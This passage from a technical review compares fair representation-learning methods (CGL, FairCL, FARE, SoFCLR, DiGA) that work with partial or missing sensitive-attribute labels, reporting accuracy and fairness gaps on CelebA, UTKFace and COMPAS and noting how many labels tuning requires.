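Pretraining that ignored skin type improved average performance but hurt the worst group, which is a reason for caution about unsupervised methods on real data. CLRC raised the worst group's score by five points and cut the gap between groups by about 40 per cent, but its overall AUC was three points lower than SupCon's.

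But this is not evidence about weak supervision of the sensitive attribute, because CLRC needs the skin type and lesion label of every training photograph. In the terms used here, it is fully supervised on both. Yap and Ng call such labels weak because their paper is mainly about coarse labels that stand in for fine ones, such as a bird's beak colour in place of its species. CLRC also doesn't try to hide skin type. Training places each photograph in the "ignored" cluster of five parts and outside it in the sixth, so the representation should reveal skin type easily.

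The size of the gain is also uncertain. The test set has 1,602 photographs, an average of 267 per skin type, and the rarest types must have fewer. Yap and Ng give standard errors for most of their experiments but not for this one.

Their other experiments do compare weak with full supervision, but the labels describe the target and no sensitive attribute is involved. On four datasets of shoes, human activities, birds and everyday objects, a contrastive method trained on the final categories was always more accurate than the best method trained on coarse labels, by 1.4 points on activities and up to 14.7 on birds. Tran and colleagues' results on three-dimensional shapes are more mixed. With 55 categories of object, a fully supervised network reached 94.4 per cent and their pair-trained network reached 82.6. When both networks had trained on only three categories and then had to represent all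 55, the pair-trained network reached 87.2 per cent and the supervised one 50.5. Labels for one task seem to help most on that task, while a representation learned from pairs can transfer better to another.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later work on CelebA has not tested this question again. *SHaSaM* (2026), a contrastive method for fair face classification, uses the "attractive" task with sex and with age as the sensitive attribute. It reports an equalized odds gap up to 2.7 points smaller than FSCL's, and also compares its method with others including gradient reversal and FairViT, a redesigned vision network. Results in this line of research improve by a few points at a time, so an accuracy of 97.9 per cent on this label would have been the result to beat.

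The autoencoder comparison by Ma and colleagues includes FFVAE but not GroupVAE, and all of its methods are fully supervised. The GVAE in this comparison is the adversarial method, not the group-averaging model of the same name that learns from pairs.

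## How many attribute labels are needed to match full supervision?

A developer can label sex in some of the photographs, train a classifier on those to guess it in the rest, and give the completed labels to a fully supervised method. This avoids the main weakness of pair supervision, which is that forming the pairs may require complete labels. On CelebA, labeling sex in about 1,600 of the 162,770 training photographs gave results close to those from complete labels, but on COMPAS, a table of about 5,000 records, labeling ethnicity for a tenth of the training data was not enough to do so. These figures include only the labels used in training, and choosing a method's settings can take many more.

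### CGL: guess the label, or draw it at random

Jung, Chun and Moon (2021), in *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels*, assume that every photograph has a target label but only some have a label for the sensitive attribute. Their method, CGL (confidence-based group label assignment), fills in the missing labels:

1. Split the labelled photographs into a large part (80 per cent) and a small part (20 per cent).
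2. Train a classifier on the large part to predict sex.
3. On the small part, find the confidence threshold that best separates the classifier's right guesses from its wrong ones.
4. Keep the guess for each unlabelled photograph if its confidence is above the threshold. Otherwise draw a label at random, in the proportions found among labelled photographs with the same target label.
5. Train any fair method on the result, as if all the labels were real.

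In the smile example, 60 of the 100 smiling people are women, so a smiling face with an uncertain guess gets the label "woman" with probability 0.6.

Random labels are wrong more often than guessed ones, but they can do less harm. A fairness penalty for equal opportunity compares smiling women with smiling men. Photographs with random labels add equally, on average, to both sides and cancel out. Jung and colleagues prove that this has the same effect as leaving those photographs out of the fairness measure, although the photographs still help train the smile classifier. Wrong guesses don't cancel out, and they can make the penalty correct a difference that doesn't exist.

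Suppose a smiling face has a 55 per cent probability of being a woman's, and 60 per cent of smiling people are women. In units of one photograph's share of all smiling faces, its true contribution to the difference between the groups is 0.55/0.6 − 0.45/0.4 = −0.21. This is negative because 55 per cent is below 60 per cent, so the face is slightly more typical of the men. A random label contributes zero on average, an error of 0.21, while the label "woman" contributes 1/0.6 = 1.67, an error of 1.88. The label "woman" has a smaller error than a random label only when the probability that the face is a woman's exceeds 80 per cent.

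The threshold rule in step 3 is less strict than this calculation. It discards the guesses below a threshold only if more than half of them are wrong. With two groups, even a poor classifier is right about half the time, so the rule should keep nearly every guess. With four groups, guesses with a confidence of 0.4 may well be wrong more often than right, and CGL would then discard some of them.

### Results with 1 to 25 per cent of the labels

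Jung and colleagues combined CGL with MFD, FairHSIC and LBC, a method that reweights the training examples. On CelebA, the target was blond hair and the sensitive attribute was sex. They compared CGL with three simpler strategies: training only on the photographs with sex labels, giving the remaining photographs random labels, and keeping every guessed label. The table shows the accuracy and equalized odds gap for MFD. With complete labels, MFD's accuracy was 90.1 per cent and its gap was 0.053.

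| Share labelled | Labelled photographs only | Random labels for the rest | Every guess kept | CGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 89.0, 0.047 | 89.0, 0.115 | 90.5, 0.054 | 89.9, 0.053 |
| 10% | 89.0, 0.040 | 87.7, 0.160 | 90.7, 0.053 | 90.9, 0.040 |
| 5% | 87.5, 0.036 | 87.8, 0.164 | 90.6, 0.051 | 90.5, 0.046 |
| 1% | 82.5, 0.086 | 86.7, 0.185 | 90.6, 0.063 | 90.1, 0.064 |

With 1 per cent of the labels, CGL matched the accuracy of full supervision, and its gap was only 0.011 wider. Training on the labelled photographs alone kept the gap small with as few as 5 per cent of the labels, but it lost accuracy because it also discarded most of the target labels. Random labels preserved more accuracy at 1 per cent, but the fairness penalty could then use only about 1,600 photographs.

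Keeping every guessed label did about as well as CGL, as one would expect if the threshold rule rarely discards a guess when there are two groups. A face usually shows a person's sex clearly, so most guesses are probably right and replacing any of them with random labels would help little.

For the other two methods, 1 per cent of the labels with CGL even appeared to beat complete labels. FairHSIC's gap was 0.093 with CGL and 0.125 with every label, and LBC's was 0.083 and 0.124. Complete labels should allow at least as good a result, so the fully supervised runs may have been unlucky or poorly tuned. Each figure is the average of only two runs, and the test set was small. It had equal numbers of photographs for each combination of hair colour and sex, and the decimals in the results are consistent with 180 of each, presumably because the standard test set has only 180 blond men. A rate near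 90 per cent measured on 180 photographs has a standard error of 2.2 points, so these results can't distinguish a gap of 0.064 from one of 0.053.

Random labels mattered more on UTKFace, where the task was to sort people into three age bands and the sensitive attribute was ethnicity, with four groups. The last column shows the largest accuracy gap between any two ethnic groups within any age band, averaged over four runs.

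| Strategy | Share labelled | Accuracy (%) | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFD, full supervision | 100% | 81.2 | 0.240 |
| MFD, labelled photographs only | 10% | 73.9 | 0.360 |
| MFD, random labels for the rest | 10% | 82.0 | 0.373 |
| MFD, every guess kept | 10% | 79.2 | 0.358 |
| MFD with CGL | 10% | 82.2 | 0.273 |

CGL came close to full supervision here, unlike keeping every guess. Fewer errors can't explain CGL's advantage, because its labels were less accurate than the plain guesses (75.2 against 77.7 per cent correct). To test whether the kind of error mattered, Jung and colleagues built an artificial classifier with the same accuracy as the real one, but with random labels in place of its wrong guesses. Training on its labels gave much fairer results than training on the real guesses, and about the same results as CGL.

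On COMPAS, where the sensitive attribute was ethnicity and the target was whether a defendant reoffended, models trained with partial labels were much less fair than those trained with complete labels. Replacing complete labels with a tenth of them plus CGL raised MFD's equalized odds gap from 0.065 to 0.108 and LBC's from 0.044 to 0.156. Accuracy was higher with fewer labels, so the models lie at different points on the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. But Jung and colleagues always chose the fairest setting above a minimum accuracy, so the partly labelled versions seem to have had no equally fair setting above that minimum. This is probably because criminal records reveal ethnicity much less clearly than a face reveals sex.

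CGL can also do worse than keeping every guess. Jung and colleagues tried it on COMPAS with an adversary, which is sensitive to wrong labels. With a quarter of the labels, the larger of the two error-rate differences was 0.180 with CGL, 0.140 with every guess kept and 0.127 with full supervision. They also warn that the guesses will be poor if the labelled examples come from a different population than the rest.

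Adding photographs without sensitive labels can help more than having complete labels on a small set. Jung and colleagues added 73,377 FairFace photographs to the 20,813 in UTKFace, using only the age labels of the added photographs and assigning their ethnicity with CGL. MFD's accuracy rose from 83.5 to 84.4 per cent, and the largest difference between groups fell from 0.250 to 0.195. They also report that an ordinary classifier trained on the combined photographs had a largest difference of 0.240, slightly better than MFD on UTKFace with every label. That comparison is doubtful because the classifier's three published figures (accuracy, average difference and largest difference) are identical to those given elsewhere in the paper for fully supervised MFD on UTKFace alone, so one set is probably a copying error.

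### When guessed labels give the wrong gap

Jung and colleagues cite earlier methods, by Chen and colleagues and by Kallus and colleagues, for estimating disparity from proxies such as surnames. A weak proxy's errors may be harmless, or at least correctable, or they may bias the measured gap in either direction, depending on which people the proxy misclassifies.

In the original smile example, the classifier predicts "smiling" for 56 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men, so ΔDP is 0.26. Suppose a proxy gets the sex of 10 people in each group wrong, and these errors are unrelated to the smile predictions. The group labeled as women then contains 90 women and 10 men, and the classifier predicts "smiling" for a fraction 0.534 of them. The fraction for the group labeled as men is 0.326. The measured gap is 0.208, which is 0.8 times the true gap.

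If the groups are equally large and the proxy is wrong for a share e of each, the measured gap is (1 − 2e) times the true gap. A developer who knows e can divide by that factor to recover the true gap. This correction may be unnecessary, because a measured gap of zero means that the true gap is also zero. A proxy that is wrong 30 per cent of the time would therefore be enough in principle, although dividing by 0.4 also multiplies the sampling error by 2.5.

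Suppose the proxy is still 90 per cent accurate, but its errors depend on the smile prediction. If the 10 men it mistakes for women all have the prediction "smiling" and the 10 women it mistakes for men all have the prediction "not smiling", the measured gap is 0.66 − 0.20 = 0.46. If the two predictions are swapped, the measured gap is 0.46 − 0.40 = 0.06. So when the true gap is 0.26, a proxy with 90 per cent accuracy can give a measured gap of 0.06, 0.21 or 0.46, depending on which people it mislabels.

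Errors that depend on the prediction are hard to avoid with photographs because the proxy and the downstream classifier use the same pixels. For example, classifiers for "attractive" and for sex may both respond to makeup. In the UTKFace experiment with artificial errors, random errors did much less harm than a real classifier's errors, which is consistent with this.

A vision-language model such as CLIP could guess the attribute without any labels by checking whether a photograph is closer to the words "a woman" or "a man". Its errors would raise the same problem, and a developer would still need some true labels to measure them.

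### FairCL: editing photographs to make counterparts

CGL uses guessed labels directly in the fairness penalty. FairCL (Zhang, Kuang and colleagues, 2023, *Fairness-Aware Contrastive Learning with Partially Annotated Sensitive Attributes*) uses them only to train an image editor. For each photograph, the editor makes one version showing a woman and one showing a man, which should otherwise be the same. FairCL's encoder needs no target labels, so its output can be used for tasks chosen later.

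The editor is a network that takes a photograph and a value for sex and generates a new photograph. It trains to make realistic images, to give them the requested sex and to preserve everything else. Since few photographs have labels, the editor and a sex classifier help to train each other:

1. Train both on the labelled photographs.
2. Use the classifier to guess the sex in the unlabelled photographs, and add those with a confidence above 0.9 to the editor's training set.
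3. Train the editor again and have it produce edited photographs.
4. Add the edited photographs that the classifier is confident about to the classifier's own training set, and train it again.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no new photographs pass the threshold.

Contrastive learning then uses the two versions of each photograph as a positive pair. The negatives are versions of other photographs that show the same sex. An encoder that records sex therefore makes the positives less similar and the negatives more similar. If recording sex lowers the similarity of every opposite-sex pair by 0.1 and raises it by 0.1 for every same-sex pair, the loss rises by 0.4 at the temperature of 0.5 that Zhang and colleagues used. FSCL has a similar effect but needs both labels for every photograph.

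The method also has a fairness setting that needs no target labels. A linear classifier repeatedly tries to predict sex from the representation, and when the loss compares photographs, it gives more weight to the coordinates the classifier relies on most. Suppose there are two coordinates, with classifier weights of 2 and 0. At a fairness setting of 0.5, the first coordinate gets 73 per cent of the total weight in the loss, and at 2 it gets 98 per cent. A difference between a woman's and a man's version in that coordinate then adds more to the loss.

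On CelebA, Zhang and colleagues used sensitive labels for 5 per cent of the photographs and tested each frozen encoder with a linear classifier. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the equalized odds gap for the target "attractive". With two sensitive attributes, the gap reported is the largest between any two of the four groups formed by sex and age. SimCLR is ordinary contrastive learning, which treats two cropped or recoloured copies of one photograph as a positive pair. G-DRO concentrates training on the group with the worst results.

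| Method | Target labels for training the encoder | Sex | Sex and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR (no sensitive labels) | none | 77.1, 0.362 | 77.7, 0.396 |
| CGL with the variational fair autoencoder | none | 72.7, 0.191 | 72.7, 0.287 |
| CGL with gradient reversal | none | 73.4, 0.213 | 73.8, 0.269 |
| FairCL | none | 75.3, 0.168 | 74.1, 0.245 |
| CGL with FSCL | 5% | 75.3, 0.174 | 74.0, 0.256 |
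| CGL with G-DRO | 5% | 73.8, 0.142 | 71.4, 0.219 |

FairCL was fairer and more accurate than both CGL combinations that also used no target labels. It also slightly outperformed CGL with FSCL, which used some target labels. Its gap between the sexes was less than half of SimCLR's, and its accuracy was 1.8 points lower. For "bags under eyes", it reduced the gap from 0.197 to 0.042 with an accuracy of 80.8 per cent, about what always answering "no" would give.

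The counterparts differ in more than sex. More than 80 per cent of the women in CelebA wear lipstick and less than 1 per cent of the men do, so the editor sometimes adds lipstick when it turns a man into a woman. The encoder then learns to ignore lipstick as well. Zhang and colleagues consider this an open problem that no existing method solves without further information. Discarding doubtful edits had a modest effect. With no confidence threshold, FairCL had an accuracy of 76.7 per cent and a gap of 0.202. A threshold of 0.99 removed 28 per cent of the data and lowered the accuracy to 75.0 per cent and the gap to 0.158.

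FairCL still outperformed ordinary contrastive learning when the edits were poor. On UTKFace, with race as the sensitive attribute, labels for a tenth of the photographs and a different editor, the changes in the edited faces weren't very obvious. When race and the target, gender, were strongly correlated in the training data, FairCL reached 89.7 per cent accuracy with a gap of 0.089 on a balanced test set, compared with 86.4 per cent and 0.131 for ordinary contrastive learning.

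### Five per cent of the labels against all of them

Zhang and colleagues didn't run FairCL with complete labels. *An Attention-based Framework for Fair Contrastive Learning* has the nearest published comparison. It compares FairCL and the CGL combinations with its own contrastive method, FARE, which is different from the decision-tree method of the same name. The contrastive FARE uses the sensitive label of every training photograph but no target labels. For each anchor, an attention mechanism learns how much weight to give each negative, based on the sensitive attributes of both photographs. It is meant to favour negatives that share the anchor's attributes, so that sex and age don't help to tell photographs apart. A second version, SparseFARE, ignores the most dissimilar negatives.

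On the task with sex and age as sensitive attributes, FARE had an accuracy of 73.7 per cent and an equalized odds gap of 0.235, compared with 74.1 per cent and 0.245 for FairCL. SparseFARE had 70.4 per cent and 0.187. FairCL's second published setting, with the fairness dial at 2, had 72.9 per cent and 0.223. Randomly using FARE about three quarters of the time and SparseFARE the rest would give almost exactly the same result. On this task, a method with 5 per cent of the labels is about as good as one with all of them.

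This tie is weaker evidence than it looks. The comparison's caption describes all the models as having partial access to sensitive labels, although FARE has complete access. The figures for FairCL and CGL come from FairCL's paper rather than new runs, and the comparison covers only one target. FARE may also not be the best way to use complete labels. In experiments by Park and colleagues, FSCL with every target and sensitive label reached 79.1 per cent accuracy and a gap of 0.115 for "attractive" and sex. With CGL and 5 per cent of both labels, it reached 75.3 per cent and 0.174. These results come from two papers with different set-ups, and the second version lacked target labels as well as sensitive ones, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the missing sensitive labels.

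### An adversary with few labels

Adversarial training adapts easily to partial labels, because only the adversary needs A. *Provable Optimization for Adversarial Fair Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (Qi, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents SoFCLR, which replaces the classification loss in the usual adversarial objective with a contrastive loss. SoFCLR trains the encoder with this loss on all photographs and trains the adversary on those labelled with A. It needs neither guessed labels nor an image editor.

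The contrastive loss compares each photograph with every other one in the dataset, but a training batch contains only a few hundred. SoFCLR therefore keeps a running average of each photograph's similarity to the others and updates it whenever the photograph appears in a batch. Qi and colleagues prove that training approaches a point where the objective no longer changes, under assumptions that include a well-behaved adversary. They also prove that the best possible encoder hides A completely if the encoder and adversary networks are both powerful enough. Neither result shows that an encoder trained against an adversary with 5 per cent of the labels will hide A from other adversaries.

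These are the results for "attractive" and sex on CelebA with 5 per cent of the sensitive labels. The third row is a baseline that adds a second contrastive loss, which takes sex into account, on the labelled photographs.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Equalized odds gap | ΔDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 80.2 | 0.256 | 0.454 |
| SimCLR | 80.1 | 0.266 | 0.450 |
| SimCLR with a conditional loss | 79.9 | 0.222 | 0.396 |
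| SoFCLR | 80.0 | 0.149 | 0.365 |

SoFCLR reduced the equalized odds gap by more than 40 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy. SimCLR's gap here is 0.266, while Zhang and colleagues found 0.362 for the same method and task, so these figures can't be used to rank SoFCLR against FairCL.

With the remaining ΔDP of 0.365, anyone can guess a person's sex from the predictions alone and be right 68 per cent of the time, averaged over the two groups. A classifier trained to predict sex from the representation could do at least as well. SoFCLR therefore made the predictions fairer but did not come close to hiding sex.

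The encoder's fairness carried over to a second dataset. Qi and colleagues trained encoders on CelebA with labels for "young" on 5 per cent of the photographs, then trained linear classifiers on UTKFace to predict gender. SoFCLR was 89.4 per cent accurate, with an equalized odds gap of 0.045 between age groups, compared with 89.0 per cent and 0.069 for SimCLR.

### Labels for tuning and testing

All these experiments used complete sensitive labels for testing, which are needed to measure the result. The problem is the labels used for tuning, because choosing a fairness weight requires measuring the gap, and that can't be done without sensitive labels.

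Qi and colleagues state that their validation set, a tenth of CelebA or about 20,300 photographs, had complete target and sensitive labels. The adversary trained on about 8,100 sensitive labels, so SoFCLR's "5 per cent" setting used two and a half times as many sensitive labels for tuning as for training. Jung and colleagues chose their fairness weights on a validation set but don't state how many of its photographs had sensitive labels. Zhang and colleagues describe no validation set for FairCL, and the attention-based study doesn't explain how its settings were chosen.

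Measuring a gap between groups can take more labels than training a good attribute classifier. A developer needs about 250 people from a group who have the target label to estimate that group's true positive rate to within five percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, if the rate is near 0.8. Men labelled attractive are 12 per cent of CelebA's training photographs, so about 2,100 random photographs labelled for sex would be enough. If the target is blond hair and blond men are only 0.9 per cent of the photographs, as the test set suggests, she would need about 27,000. The labelled 1 per cent in CGL's smallest experiment would contain about 15 blond men. She can use fewer labels by labelling sex only on photographs with blond hair, since she already has the target labels.

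A method that matches full supervision with 1,600 training labels may therefore depend on many thousands of labels for tuning. A fairer test would draw the validation photographs from the labelled share, as CGL does when it sets its confidence threshold, and report the total number of labels used.

### No sensitive labels at all

Some methods train without sensitive labels. One kind gives more weight to the examples with the highest loss, in the hope that these belong to the disadvantaged group. Jung and colleagues object that such methods aim to improve the worst results, which doesn't necessarily make groups equal. Doing nothing about the attribute is clearly not enough, since SimCLR, which used no sensitive labels, had the widest gaps in FairCL's comparison.

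DiGA, a later method by several of the FairCL researchers, tries to discover the attribute from the target labels. Zhang and colleagues (2024) start from a generative model that turns a vector of numbers (a code) into a face. They train two linear classifiers on the codes to predict smiling, one more strongly regularized than the other. If smiling and sex are correlated in the data, both classifiers rely partly on sex, but to different degrees.

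Suppose the first classifier's direction is 1 part smile and 0.6 parts sex, and the second's is 1 part smile and 0.2 parts sex. Subtracting the second from the first leaves only sex. Moving a face's code along this new direction changes the person's apparent sex but keeps the smile. DiGA edits each photograph by random amounts in both directions, and contrastive learning then trains the model to give the edited versions similar representations.

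The right amounts to subtract are unknown, so DiGA tries many combinations and checks whether the smile stays the same. A person can judge this from a few images, or CLIP can. DiGA needs this step because, as Zhang and colleagues note, earlier work proved that target labels alone can't guarantee a fair model. The approach depends on the bias it is meant to remove. If smiling and sex are uncorrelated in the training data, neither classifier uses sex, so subtracting can't isolate it. If smiling also correlates with age, the new direction may change both sex and age.

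A search without labels may also find a group that the developer wasn't looking for. KM and Jain (2026), in *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA*, study principal component analysis, which compresses records by keeping the few directions that preserve most of the variation. Their algorithm divides a dataset in two, moving one record at a time to maximize the difference in how much each part loses by sharing a compressed representation with the other. On a student dropout dataset, the worst-served group differed mainly in features of the institution and the course that stand in for social disadvantage, and gender was a secondary factor. The method audits a representation but doesn't hide sensitive attributes, and someone still has to decide whether the group it finds matters.
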